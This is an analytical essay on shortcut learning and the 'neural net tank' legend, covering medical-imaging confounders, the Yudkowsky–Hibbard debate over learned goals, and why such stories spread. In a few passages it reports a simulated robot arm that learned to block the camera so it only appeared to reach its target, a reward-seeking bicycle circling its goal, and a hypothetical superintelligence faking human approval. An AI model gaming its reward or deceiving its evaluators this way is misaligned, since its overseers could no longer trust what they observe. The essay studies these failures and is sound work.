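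How well is easy to work out. There were roughly 42,400 pictures from Mount Sinai and 112,100 from the NIH, so about 92% of the pneumonia pictures and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai. Take a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture and knows nothing else. A random pneumonia picture outranks a random healthy one if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and half of the ties count as well:

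AUROC = 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

A rule with no medical content scores 86 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The network trained on both sources scored 93.1 on held-out pictures from those two sources and 81.5 on pictures from a third, Indiana University.

That drop is real but easy to misread. Within any one hospital, the hospital cue is the same for every patient, so it can't help rank them. Even a doctor at Mount Sinai would therefore not have seen the performance that the 93.1 suggested. The shortcut first distorted the estimate of how good the network was. It would harm patients later, if someone bought the system because of that estimate. Only three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals showed a significant loss.

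*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* includes among its first examples pneumonia models that used hospital identifiers and dementia models that used image quality. Branwen quotes a less formal report from Dan Piponi, who wrote in 2017 that at work he had seen a diagnostic network use the annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, which was informative because hospitals specialise in different injuries.

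In *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American arthritis study to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee X-ray can't show. The networks scored 73 for beer and 63 for beans, where guessing would score 50. The researchers chose absurd labels on purpose, but the networks found cues that nobody had planted. The networks could also learn to predict other details, including the clinic and the make of the X-ray machine.

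The beer score can't be dismissed as all artefact, because men have larger knees than women and drink more beer on average. That link would hold in another hospital, whereas differences between clinics would not. The experiment can't show how much each contributes, and it includes no fair test in which accuracy might fall. It is useful as a warning to researchers who train a network on a more plausible label, get 73, and announce that the disease is visible in the bone.

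### When the cue carries information

Rulers in photographs of skin are a harder case to judge. Dermatologists tend to measure the spots that worry them, so in the pictures behind a skin-cancer classifier by Esteva and colleagues, those with rulers were more likely to show cancer. Novoa, one of the researchers, told a reporter that the algorithm was more likely to call a spot malignant if a ruler was beside it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that the paper doesn't mention the problem, and asks whether it would do harm in practice, since dermatologists will keep measuring.

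Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler appears beside 60% of the malignant spots in a collection and 20% of the benign ones. Seeing a ruler then multiplies the odds of cancer by 60/20 = 3, and seeing no ruler multiplies them by 40/80 = ½. If the skin alone would justify a probability of 30%, a classifier that uses the ruler correctly gives a probability of 56% when there is a ruler and 18% when there isn't.

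In the clinic where the pictures came from, the 56% for pictures with a ruler and the 18% for pictures without one are both right. But the doctor put the ruler there because she was already worried, so the 56% partly reflects her own opinion, and she may mistake it for a second opinion. A person who photographs a mole at home without a ruler gets 18% however bad the mole looks, which is dangerously low. The right figure for that person is 30%, because the lack of a ruler means nothing at home.

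Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial program, Moleanalyzer-Pro, on pictures of the same spots with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The ink raised the program's cancer scores, and the share of benign moles that it correctly classified as benign fell from about 84% to about 46%.

Branwen replies that this doesn't prove dataset bias. The existing training pictures are realistic and include ink, and if doctors mark the spots they suspect, a program that treats ink as a sign of suspicion may do better with real patients. His objection to the word "bias" is fair, and he is right that only a field trial in several hospitals, with follow-up of every patient, could settle the matter. But the shortcut could still cause harm, because a hospital that marks every mole before removal, suspicious or not, would get something close to the 46%. The experiment shows that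 ink strongly influences the output, and it shows what happens where ink carries no information, but not how many such places there are.

### How common and how severe?

Branwen thinks failures like the one in the legend surely happen sometimes but are neither common nor especially serious. If they were, he writes, people could name plenty of deployed systems that dataset bias had made useless, "rather than repeating a fiction from 50 years ago". He points to a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained classifiers on one image collection and tested them on another. A car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars and 36% on PASCAL's, and performance didn't fall close to zero for any pair of collections.

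The cases in this section can be set against that.

| Case | Cue | Usual test | When the cue changes | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Ground | About 99% | 50–60% | Benchmark |
| ATRNet-STAR | Ground, among other things | 96.8% | 22.8% | Benchmark |
| Insects | Bubbles | "Surprisingly good" | Not reported | Research project |
| PASCAL horses | Copyright tag | 80 (average precision) | Single pictures change class | Benchmark |
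| Pneumonia | Hospital | 93.1 (AUROC) | 81.5 | Research project |
| Moles | Ink | 84% of benign moles passed | 46% | Commercial product |

Branwen's claim is literally true. None of these is a deployed system that turned out to be worthless, and the only one on sale kept much of its ability. The clearest failure in real use on his list involved dogs rather than a computer. In the Second World War, the Soviet army used its own tanks to train dogs to seek out tanks. In battle, the dogs ran to Soviet tanks instead of German ones, perhaps because they knew the smell of the fuel.

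There is a simple reason why total failure should be rare. Suppose a classifier identifies a share *u* of the pictures from the object itself and follows the cue in the rest. If the cue is right in a share *r* of those, its accuracy is

*u* + (1 − *u*) *r*

In the legend, *u* is zero because the classifier ignores the tanks. In real pictures, the object nearly always contributes something to the classification. For MSTAR with swapped ground, *r* would be about 0.1 if the new ground came at random from the ten classes, and an accuracy of 50% to 60% would then put *u* at roughly one half. This is a crude estimate, since vehicles pasted onto strange ground may confuse a network for other reasons.

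A partial failure is not obviously less dangerous than a complete one. People will notice within a week if a detector does no better than chance. But a detector whose score drops from 93 to 82, or that works on tanks and fails on one type of personnel carrier, can stay in service for a long time with a respectable average score.

Branwen also expects developers to see warning signs before deployment, and he calls the problem self-limiting because a system can learn from its mistakes. The first claim holds for the insects and the fishing boats but not for the horse tags or the radar pictures. The competition ran for years without anyone noticing the tags, and researchers kept reporting scores near 99% on MSTAR for two decades after Schumacher's warning. The second claim holds only if someone discovers the mistakes. People quickly notice a mislabelled holiday photograph, but a melanoma that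 a program passed as harmless may be found a year later at another hospital, and nobody may ever connect it with the program.

Some suspected cases are never properly tested. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported that a network could pick out criminals from standard portrait photographs. They later explained that the criminals' pictures were government-issued, while most of the others came from the websites of companies and law firms. The network may have learned to tell these sources apart, much as the tank detector was said to have told apart two rolls of film. Branwen is highly sceptical of the result but knows of no direct attempt to replicate it.

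His challenge to name the useless systems therefore proves less than it seems to. Companies and armies have little reason to publish their failures. The published cases also can't show how common shortcuts are, because researchers write up the ones they find and nobody counts the datasets they checked and found clean. Shaya proposes that every paper on radar recognition report what a network scores with the vehicle removed and with only the vehicle visible. This would take two extra training runs for each result, and after a few years researchers could count how many of these networks relied on shortcuts.

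## What has been argued from the tank story, and do the arguments hold?

Most people who have argued from the tank story use it to illustrate how machines learn. An invented illustration can do that as well as a real one, so their arguments depend little on how often shortcuts cause real failures. They draw very different lessons from the story. Fernando Pereira took it as a reminder about statistics, and Fraser as an example of how hard it is to understand a neural network. The Dreyfus brothers concluded that a network would have to resemble a human brain, and Yudkowsky that training by example is a dangerous way to give a superintelligent machine its goals. All four arguments rely on the same piece of logic, which would hold even if the events in the story never happened.

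### When the examples can't decide

Suppose two rules, *f* and *g*, give the correct label for every training example but different labels for some other picture. Any score that depends only on the training examples is the same for both, so the examples can't favour either. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

P(*f* | data) / P(*g* | data) = [P(*f*) / P(*g*)] × [P(data | *f*) / P(data | *g*)]

Both rules reproduce every label, so the last fraction is 1 and the learner still prefers whichever rule it preferred at the start. Researchers call this built-in preference inductive bias. In a neural network it comes from the design, the starting weights and the training method, and it often favours simple cues.

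Yudkowsky shows how much depends on these preferences by counting the possible rules for sorting pictures into yes and no. A black-and-white picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible pictures, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the power of that number. With only 2 × 2 pixels, there are 16 possible pictures and 2<sup>16</sup> rules. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 rules still fit. For each of the other six pictures, 32 of those rules give yes and 32 give no, so a learner that gave every rule equal weight would have learned nothing about those six.

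So any learner that generalises must prefer some rules to others. The count doesn't show that it will prefer the wrong ones. More examples help, since a single photograph of a tank in sunshine rules out brightness as a perfect rule. But some rival rules will remain unless the training set includes every picture the learner will ever have to classify.

### Any model fitted to data

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Pereira from the online debate about hidden discrimination by banks. He argued that the worry applied to "any decision model trained from data", including Bayesian models and decision trees. Any fitted model reproduces the regularities in its data, including accidental ones. Pereira called this a case of "garbage in, garbage out".

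The story alone wouldn't prove his conclusion, because it involves only one neural network. The logic of the two rules supports his conclusion because that logic applies to any learner. So does the copyright tag on the horse pictures, which an older, non-neural classifier learned to use and a neural network did not use. Different models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same data. For example, a threshold unit can easily measure brightness, whereas a decision tree that checks one pixel at a time would need many checks to measure it equally well.

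"Garbage" is a slightly misleading word for the tank photographs, though. In the usual story every label is correct and the fault lies in the collection as a whole, so someone who checked the pictures one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

### Can nobody look inside?

Fraser concludes that any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is "virtually impossible to analyze and understand". Null and Lobur's textbook lowered the limit to between 10 and 20. The reasoning seems to be that for a long time nobody could work out why the network failed, and that people would have known quickly if they could have seen how it reached its answers.

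Even if all this happened, it would show only that one team had trouble understanding one network. The team also found the likely cause, by looking at the photographs instead of the weights. And the story could easily have been different. In the 2001 blog post's version, someone finds the error by analysing the network, which would support the opposite conclusion.

The number of neurons or weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. A threshold unit that measures brightness may have thousands of weights, but they are all about equal, so a picture of them would be an even grey square. Branwen makes a similar point about modern image networks, whose early filters normally look like lines, curves and other simple shapes. He expects that a researcher would notice if they didn't. He also suggests having the network mark which pixels belong to the tank, because one that had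 learned only brightness would do no better than chance. These checks suit brightness better than other shortcuts, since a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag could have ordinary filters.

Fraser is right that you can't tell from a good score which rule a network has learned, and explanation methods have a poor record of finding cues nobody expects. But the mistake didn't happen because the network was hard to understand. A single threshold unit, whose weights can all be inspected, could have learned brightness from the same photographs. A more transparent network would only have helped people discover the problem sooner.

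### Must a network share our brain?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus tell the story in an article about expertise. They thought that AI based on hand-written rules had failed, because experts don't work by following rules, and that neural networks were more promising. But they doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Their argument has four steps:

1. An intelligent network must give the same output for new inputs of the same type.
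2. Examples don't settle what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence have more than one possible answer, and people agree because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.
3. The tank network did generalise, but its definition of the type was not the one its makers had in mind.
4. To generalise as people do, a network must therefore "share size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization with the human brain".

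The first three steps apply the logic of the two rules, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A network needs preferences that lead to the right answers, and a human brain with a human upbringing is one source of such preferences, but the story doesn't show that it is the only one. If the army had photographed tanks in both kinds of weather, the same network might have learned the tanks' shape without becoming more like a brain.

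A human brain would not be enough either. Someone who had never heard of tanks, and had to work out what distinguished the two piles of photographs, might well choose the weather. This supports the last item on the brothers' list, socialization, because such a person lacks familiarity with tanks.

In his book, Hubert Dreyfus draws a milder conclusion from the story, that a network must share "our commonsense understanding of the world". This is more plausible, but it comes close to restating the problem, since knowing which generalisations are reasonable is a large part of common sense.

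The article also weakens its own list by allowing that networks might become expert in isolated fields such as chess, where human needs and social training matter little. Chess programs that use neural networks have since surpassed every human player, though they are not as large as a brain and had no childhood. But chess is an easy case, because a program can play as many games as it needs and the rules determine who won, whereas no comparable rules determine whether a photograph shows a tank.

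The brothers also distrusted networks because, they wrote, networks with different starting weights or training methods could agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. They complained too that the published successes came from training many networks and reporting the one that did best on extra test cases. That complaint was sound, because if 20 networks guess at random on 100 pictures, half of them with tanks, the best will typically get about 59 right.

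Later experiments suggest that networks tend to learn the same simple cue when one is available, rather than disagreeing completely. For example, they used the handwritten digits and ignored the cars and trucks. This is worse for the user, who could detect random disagreement by training two networks and comparing their answers on new pictures. Two networks that have both learned to detect the weather will make the same mistakes, so the comparison won't reveal them.

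Dennis Polis drew a larger conclusion in a 2012 book on God, science and the mind, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also quotes. Because the network didn't know what its makers intended, he called its training "mindless" and used the case to argue that connectionism doesn't explain awareness. But the Soviet army's anti-tank dogs didn't know what their trainers intended either, and made a similar mistake, and few people would conclude that dogs aren't aware of anything.

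### A machine that learns to recognise smiles

Yudkowsky told the tank story to criticise a proposal by Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard suggested first building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as emotional values, so that people's happiness would reinforce the complex machines' behaviour. Hibbard thought this safer than giving machines laws. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he compared such laws to the fixed rules of an expert system and argued that they wouldn't work, much as the Dreyfus brothers had argued about AI in general.

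Yudkowsky's objection goes like this:

1. Many concepts fit any set of example smiles. "A smiling human face" is one, and "anything shaped like a smiling face" is another.
2. Which concept the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, which may not match what its makers have in mind.
3. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work whichever concept it has learned.
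4. A superintelligent machine could produce things to which only the wrong concept applies, such as microscopic smiley faces.
5. The machine might therefore behave well throughout its development and then fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

If the tank story were true, it would illustrate the first two steps. The third step corresponds to the researchers' held-out photographs, which couldn't reveal the problem either. The fourth is a separate claim about very powerful machines, and a tank detector is not evidence for or against it. The premises support only the conclusion that the disaster might happen, and they don't show how likely it is.

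Yudkowsky's case is also harder than the army's. The tank researchers could have taken photographs in other weather, but nobody can collect examples of situations that no one has yet imagined. In his example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, because nobody then had to consider life support when deciding who was alive.

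Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI and global risk, argues that a superintelligent machine would follow its makers' intentions only if they had managed to program it to do so. Knowing what they had meant would not be enough, because the code is the machine itself, not a set of instructions that the machine interprets.

Yudkowsky's essay makes a second argument that doesn't depend on the tank story. Even if the machine learned exactly what Hibbard means by a human smile, Yudkowsky writes, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it was powerful enough. The examples would have taught the intended concept, but maximising smiles would be the wrong goal.

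### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people can, and wouldn't be fooled by tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky answered that telling things apart is easy, and that the hard part is deciding which ones belong together. Everyone can tell the *Mona Lisa* from a living woman, but someone sorting paintings might still group it with the smiling faces. This is a good answer, because the examples don't settle which differences matter, even for a learner that can detect more of them.

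In June 2006, the two men argued on public mailing lists about a draft of the chapter. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, wrote that other researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published his. Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky hadn't demonstrated a general problem and was relying on particular examples, such as primitive neural networks. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, also accused him of confusing one kind of network with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Hibbard wrote that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them.

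Yudkowsky was right that the problem is general, because no algorithm can learn a distinction that its examples don't contain. Separating motives from means doesn't avoid the problem, since under Hibbard's proposal the machine's motives would also come from examples. But Hibbard was right that one primitive network, which may never have existed, is poor evidence about which concept a much better algorithm would learn.

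Hibbard had already revised his proposal in 2004. In the new version, people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's recognition of happiness, and happiness would then reinforce its actions. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might manufacture vast numbers of things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" This is a serious problem once a machine can control its own feedback. Until then, the revision is an improvement, because people can correct the machine when an unexpected case comes up.

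### A mistake is not a goal

The tank detector only sorted the pictures that people gave it, and its mistakes didn't affect which picture came next. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument have therefore pointed out that a classifier is not an agent, and that nobody knows how to turn one into the goal of a general intelligence.

This is a fair objection to the claim that the tank story alone shows that AI is dangerous. But a classifier's errors can matter more when an agent is trying to maximise its output. Suppose a recogniser wrongly accepts one in a million possible situations. A test on 1,000 random situations would almost certainly find no errors. An agent that searched through a billion would find about 1,000, and if any of them scored higher than every real success, it would choose an error.

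Something similar has happened on a small scale. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues with a simulated robot arm. The arrangement was much like Hibbard's: one network learned to predict human evaluations, and the system controlling the arm was trained to maximise the predicted score. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, where it only appeared to have reached the target.

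Some recent arguments about Yudkowsky's essay concern the smiley faces and leave out the tanks. Critics point out that a large language model, if asked, correctly says that people don't want tiny molecular smiley faces. They conclude that training taught the model a category that Yudkowsky thought it couldn't, and that he was wrong to reason from the number of possible concepts, because learners don't choose among them at random. Defenders reply that a model trained to please human raters would give this answer anyway, and that the issue is what a machine pursues, not what it can recognise.

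The critics have good evidence that learned concepts can match human ones more closely than the essay suggests. But the smiley face is a weak test. The example and its expected answer have been online since at least 2008, so the models have probably trained on them. An unfamiliar case would be a better test, especially if the model had to act on its judgement.

### Rewards that more data can't correct

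Branwen thinks dataset bias, where people's carelessness with data makes a machine do its intended task badly, is a smaller danger than giving a machine the wrong reward. He argues that no amount of data will correct such a reward, and that the better a machine learns, the more effectively it pursues the wrong objective.

In the tank story, the labels were right, but both the intended rule and the shortcut fitted them, so new photographs could have distinguished the two rules. When the reward is wrong, the examples themselves come from the wrong rule, so adding more of them only confirms it.

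One of Branwen's examples is a simulated bicycle that learned to circle its goal because it was rewarded for moving closer but not penalised for moving away. If the goal is 100 metres away and each metre closer earns one point, riding straight there earns 100 points. Riding ten metres closer and ten metres back earns 10 points, so after 11 round trips the bicycle has earned more than it would by arriving, and it can continue indefinitely. Recording more rides wouldn't fix this, but changing the reward to subtract a point for each metre ridden away from the goal would, because every round trip would then earn nothing.

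| Case | What is wrong | Would more varied examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank detector | The labels fit two rules | Yes |
| Machine that counts tiny smiley faces as smiles | The labels fit two rules | Yes, for cases people can foresee |
| Machine that forces people to smile | It learned the right concept, but the goal is wrong | No |
| Circling bicycle | The reward favours circling | No |

Branwen also writes that badly chosen objectives are far more common than serious dataset bias, but he gives no count. Most of his examples come from games and simulations, where the failures were obvious and harmless. People who worry about dataset bias could fairly challenge him, as he challenges them, to name deployed systems made useless by the problem he considers more common.

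Both explanations fit an error from 2015, when Google Photos labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Branwen suggests that the training set may have contained too few Black faces, which would be dataset bias, or that the program may have treated all mislabellings as equally bad, which would be a wrong objective. If labelling a person as an animal is 1,000 times as bad as the reverse, the program should choose the animal label only when its probability is above about 99.9%, instead of 50%, and more photographs wouldn't teach it to use that threshold. Google didn't explain the error, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

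The two dangers also overlap when a machine learns its reward from people's judgements, as in Hibbard's proposal and the robot-arm experiment. The reward may then be wrong because the examples were too limited, and better examples may correct it. With a second camera, for instance, the evaluators could have seen that the arm hadn't reached the target. The tank story is most relevant to AI safety in cases like this, where a learned classifier supplies the goal.

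Arguments about the risks of AI can instead use only cases in which real harm occurred. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* examines thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with precedents in which a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. The tank detector, the husky classifier and the circling bicycle would not meet that standard.

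## Why do teachers keep telling the stories, and should they?

Teachers who want to warn students about shortcuts could use real examples, such as Dietterich's bubbles or the copyright tags on the horse pictures, but many still choose the husky and the tanks. The collected versions of these two stories show what tellers changed, but not why they told them. Psychologists have studied why people repeat other stories, mostly about disgusting accidents and the music of Mozart. Their results can suggest why teachers repeat the husky and tank stories, but the studies didn't test those explanations.

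### The marks of a legend

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen finds that the tank story has features of an urban legend. It has a moral, a respected institution, no known source and shifting details. It also has a clear dramatic arc and plays on a common worry, the distrust of neural networks, which he thinks is as old as the networks themselves. He adds that the story is "too good not to pass along", so even writers who are sure it is a legend repeat it.

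The husky story has most of the same features.

| Feature | Tank story | Husky story |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | A good score can hide a shortcut | The same |
| Respected institution | The army or the Pentagon | University researchers |
| Source | None found | A published paper |
| Details that shift | Decade, army, weather, cue | Grass or no grass, which animal had the snow, whether the flaw was deliberate |
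| Common worry | Machines that nobody understands | The same |
| Surprise | The network learned the sky | The classifier learned the snow |

Only the source distinguishes the two stories. The list may be more useful for describing what makes a story easy to repeat than for testing whether it is true. Psychologists have tested some of its items with other legends.

### Which legends people pass on

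Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, asked 63 Duke University students to rate urban legends from websites and books. Each student read 16 of the 112 legends, 76 of which were chosen because they contained something disgusting. The students rated how each legend made them feel, whether it was plausible, whether it had a moral, and how willing they would be to pass it on.

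The researchers put all the ratings into one regression to predict how willing students were to pass a legend on. Interest had the largest coefficient (0.49), followed by plausibility (0.34), believable characters (0.30), disgust (0.27) and surprise (0.24). Students were less willing to pass on legends with a rich plot (−0.24). Neither a moral nor practical information made a significant difference.

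The tank story does well on most of this list. It is surprising, it is plausible to anyone who knows how networks learn, and its plot fits into five sentences. But the result for morals counts against the idea that the story survives because of its lesson. That result shouldn't be applied directly to teachers, for two reasons. Few of the legends had much of a moral (the average rating was 2.6 out of 7), so the study had little chance to detect an effect. Also, a student entertaining a friend doesn't need a lesson, whereas a lecturer usually starts with one and looks for a story to go with it.

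All these legends had also succeeded enough for somebody to put them on a website or in a book, so the ratings can't show how they differed from stories that people heard once and forgot.

A second experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, because Heath and colleagues changed the stories. They wrote mild, medium and strong versions of 12 legends, and 42 students each read one version of every legend. In the mild version of one, a man smells something odd in his soft drink, finds a dead rat and doesn't drink. In the strong version, he swallows pieces of the rat. Students were more willing to pass on the strong versions than the mild ones, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, although they found these the least plausible. They were no more willing to pass on the medium versions than the mild ones. In a third study, the researchers counted how many of ten websites listed each of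 the 76 disgusting legends. A legend's chance of appearing on one more site was about 20% higher for each additional disgusting element.

"They're selected not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons," Heath told Stanford Magazine in *Legendary Subjects*. But plausibility also helped in both of his experiments with students. The emotion he manipulated was disgust, which neither the tank story nor the wolf story evokes, but people may also give up some plausibility for a stronger effect in stories like these. That would fit the way the tank story changed, from researchers who find their own mistake to unmanned tanks that fire at nothing.

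Kaufman suggested in *Detecting Tanks* that people like the story because it lets them feel superior to the experts. The experiment with 12 legends supports this idea a little. Students were slightly more willing to pass on legends that made them feel contempt (a coefficient of 0.09), though they showed no sign of gloating over the characters' suffering.

### Mozart for babies

The husky story is more like a scientific legend than like the story of the rat in the soft drink. Bangerter and Heath use the term for a widespread belief that began with a scientific study and then changed until it differed in essential ways from what scientists understand. They studied one such legend in *The Mozart effect* (2004). Because the original study is known, they could measure how the belief had changed, which is rarely possible with a legend.

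In a 1993 study in *Nature*, college students scored the equivalent of 8 or 9 IQ points higher on a spatial reasoning test after listening to a Mozart sonata for ten minutes than after sitting in silence or listening to relaxation instructions. By 1999, a review of 16 such studies had found that the overall effect was negligible. By then, Georgia had passed a bill to give new mothers free classical CDs, and Florida had passed one requiring state-funded day-care centres to play classical music every day.

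Bangerter and Heath found 478 articles about the Mozart effect in the 50 largest American newspapers between October 1993 and July 2002. In 1994, 80% of them mentioned college students, the only people in the original experiment. After 2000, about 30% did. The share that mentioned babies rose from 0% in 1995 to 55% in 1999, although no one had studied music and intelligence in babies.

In its first year, the original Mozart paper got seven newspaper mentions, close to the average of 5.8 for ten other *Nature* papers from the same weeks. By the end of that year, the other papers had received about 90% of all the attention they would ever get, while the Mozart paper had received 9%. Lasting interest came only in 1997 and 1998, with a popular book and the two state bills. Most of the shift towards children and babies had happened by then. The researchers wonder whether the idea had to change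 before it could spread widely.

Bangerter and Heath also suggest that the Mozart effect idea spread because it gave worried parents something to do. Across 34 states, newspapers wrote more about the effect where teacher pay, test scores and school spending were low. This fits their theory, but they had no direct measure of parents' worry, and states with poor schools differ from others in many ways.

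The husky story also lost a limiting fact, that the researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier would fail. A developer who knows this can reasonably reply that he doesn't choose his photographs that way, but if he hears that the snow got in by accident, he has reason to think the same could happen to him. Leaving out the intent makes the story relevant to everyone who trains a classifier, much as leaving out that the subjects were college students made the Mozart story relevant to everyone with a baby.

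Heath's results on surprise would also support a simpler explanation: a speaker who begins by admitting that the classifier is bad gives away the ending. This explanation fits the timing better. It took years for the Mozart effect to become a claim about babies, but the husky authors left their intent out of the text of their own slides within months of the paper, without any influence from newspapers or worried parents.

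To find out how common this is, someone could collect retellings of the husky story year by year, as Bangerter and Heath did for the Mozart effect, and count how many mention that the researchers planted the snow. Comparing talks with written accounts would help separate the two explanations, since a writer has less reason than a speaker to save the surprise for the end.

### Why a citation isn't enough

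A story can be retold inaccurately even when it has a published source, because often nobody looks the source up. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking citation errors, reports that Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology and found that in 7.2% of them the cited article didn't support the claim at all. In psychology, *Telephone Games* reports that 9.5% of 3,347 checked claims completely mischaracterised the earlier finding.

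Most citations are therefore not badly wrong, but errors accumulate when people copy from each other. If each writer takes a fact from the previous writer instead of the original, and each has a 9.5% chance of getting it completely wrong, the chance that the fact survives *n* steps is 0.905<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about one half after seven steps. Real chains don't follow this calculation exactly, since some writers check the fact and some errors cancel out, but many chains are that long when a thousand lecturers tell a story from memory.

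A claim can also gather citations without ever having had evidence behind it. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for it. They found the estimate 37 times in popular media and in 76 academic articles, which had been cited 4,125 times in total. Some writers had changed the number or what it referred to. The tank story seems to have spread in much the same way, with textbooks and lecture notes relying on one another, except that the lichen estimate can be traced to an original source.

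Corrections don't reliably stop this. The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people behave differently when they know that someone is observing them, and it takes its name from studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s. Several researchers have since argued that the factory data don't show it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked up 613 articles that cite one of three such critiques:

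| Critique | Articles that affirm the effect | Neutral | Reject the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 |
| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 468 | 105 | 40 |

Of the 468 articles that affirm the Hawthorne effect, 404 cite the critique as though it supported the effect. Letrud and Hernes suspect that many of the writers hadn't read it. They concede that the critiques may have convinced many other people, who would have stopped mentioning the effect and so don't appear in the count. Branwen's essay may likewise have persuaded lecturers to stop telling the tank story without leaving any record of it.

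The husky paper is open to this kind of misuse, because people still cite it as an example of an accident even though it says plainly that the shortcut was intended. Refuting a story may also give it more publicity, at least for a while. The largest burst of newspaper interest in the Mozart effect came in 1999, when the negative review appeared, though two books on the subject came out at about the same time. Interest then gradually declined.

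People who correct legends can also start them. A well-known explanation for the belief that spinach is rich in iron is that scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point, making the figure ten times too high. Ole Bjørn Rekdal examined this explanation in his 2014 article *Academic Urban Legends*. According to a summary of his findings in The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, the explanation contains as many mistakes and unsupported statements as the belief it was supposed to correct.

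Rekdal followed the citations back to a 1981 article by Terence Hamblin. According to the Chartered College of Teaching, Hamblin wrote that other scientists had discovered the error in the 1930s, but he gave no reference. Both Hamblin and a later writer who repeated the story saw themselves as fighting bad science. In 2010 another researcher, Sutton, argued that contamination, or confusion between fresh and dried spinach, would better explain the high figure. The question may still be open, because a decimal error does seem to have occurred somewhere in the old research on spinach.

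As with the tank story, the advice people drew from the decimal story was sound even though the story was bad. *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, a discussion forum post by skybrian, quotes Rekdal's explanation that spinach has about as much iron as other green vegetables and also contains substances that hinder the body from absorbing it.

Anyone who corrects the tank story should be careful not to replace "the army's network learned the weather" with another poorly supported claim. There is only thin evidence that Fredkin made it all up, or that the Philco researchers avoided the mistake. A teacher can safely tell a class that nobody has found a source for the story.

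### Do students remember stories better?

Teachers often defend anecdotes by saying that students remember them. Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, combined 150 comparisons from 37 articles in which people read or heard a story or an explanatory text and then took a test on it. Scores were higher for stories by an average of 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.79). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person given a story would do better than about 71% of the people given an explanatory text.

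That is a substantial advantage, but the evidence for it is weaker than the total of 33,078 participants suggests. About 24,700 of them come from a single paper on a reading-comprehension test. Only eight studies controlled for what the two texts were about. Their average was similar, at 0.57, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so these studies alone can't rule out that stories have no advantage. Without that control, a story about a family quarrel may be easier to remember than an essay on geology simply because its subject is easier.

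Nearly all the tests came straight after the reading, but a teacher wants students to remember the point a year later, when they have a dataset of their own. Only four studies tested people after a delay, and their result was 0.53, with an interval from −0.31 to 1.36.

Mar and colleagues also found signs that journals had preferred studies in which stories did well, at least in the research on memory. They asked other researchers for unpublished work and received two studies, which contributed six comparisons. All six favoured the explanatory text, by 2 to 8 percentage points. These comparisons were small and came from the same laboratory, so they don't outweigh the other 144.

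In *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko studied a question closer to the teacher's. They gave 90 undergraduates facts about blood circulation, either in a story or in an ordinary explanation. According to figures that Mar and colleagues took from the study, students scored 34% on memory with the story and 30% or 31% with the explanations. On comprehension, they scored 17% with the story and between 18% and 20% with the explanations. So a story may add very little when the facts are the same.

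Mar and colleagues themselves warn against forcing all teaching into the form of a story. None of this research measures whether students who hear the tank story later check the backgrounds in their own photographs. That outcome matters most here, and students could remember the story perfectly without checking.

Dietterich may have known the tank story and still made the same mistake. His joke about an apocryphal mistake shows that he knew the story by the time he described the bubbles, and he probably knew it before his students took the pictures. This is only one case, and researchers whom the story saved from the mistake would have had nothing to report. But the lesson he drew was to randomise the order of the photographs, and a specific procedure like that is easier to follow than the moral of a story.

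### The case for dropping the tanks

Fraser is right that it hardly matters to the logic of shortcuts whether the tank story is true. Mathematics teachers also use made-up examples, such as the trains in word problems. Whitby and Rugg told the story to beginners as an illustration, warning them that it was, or probably was, a myth.

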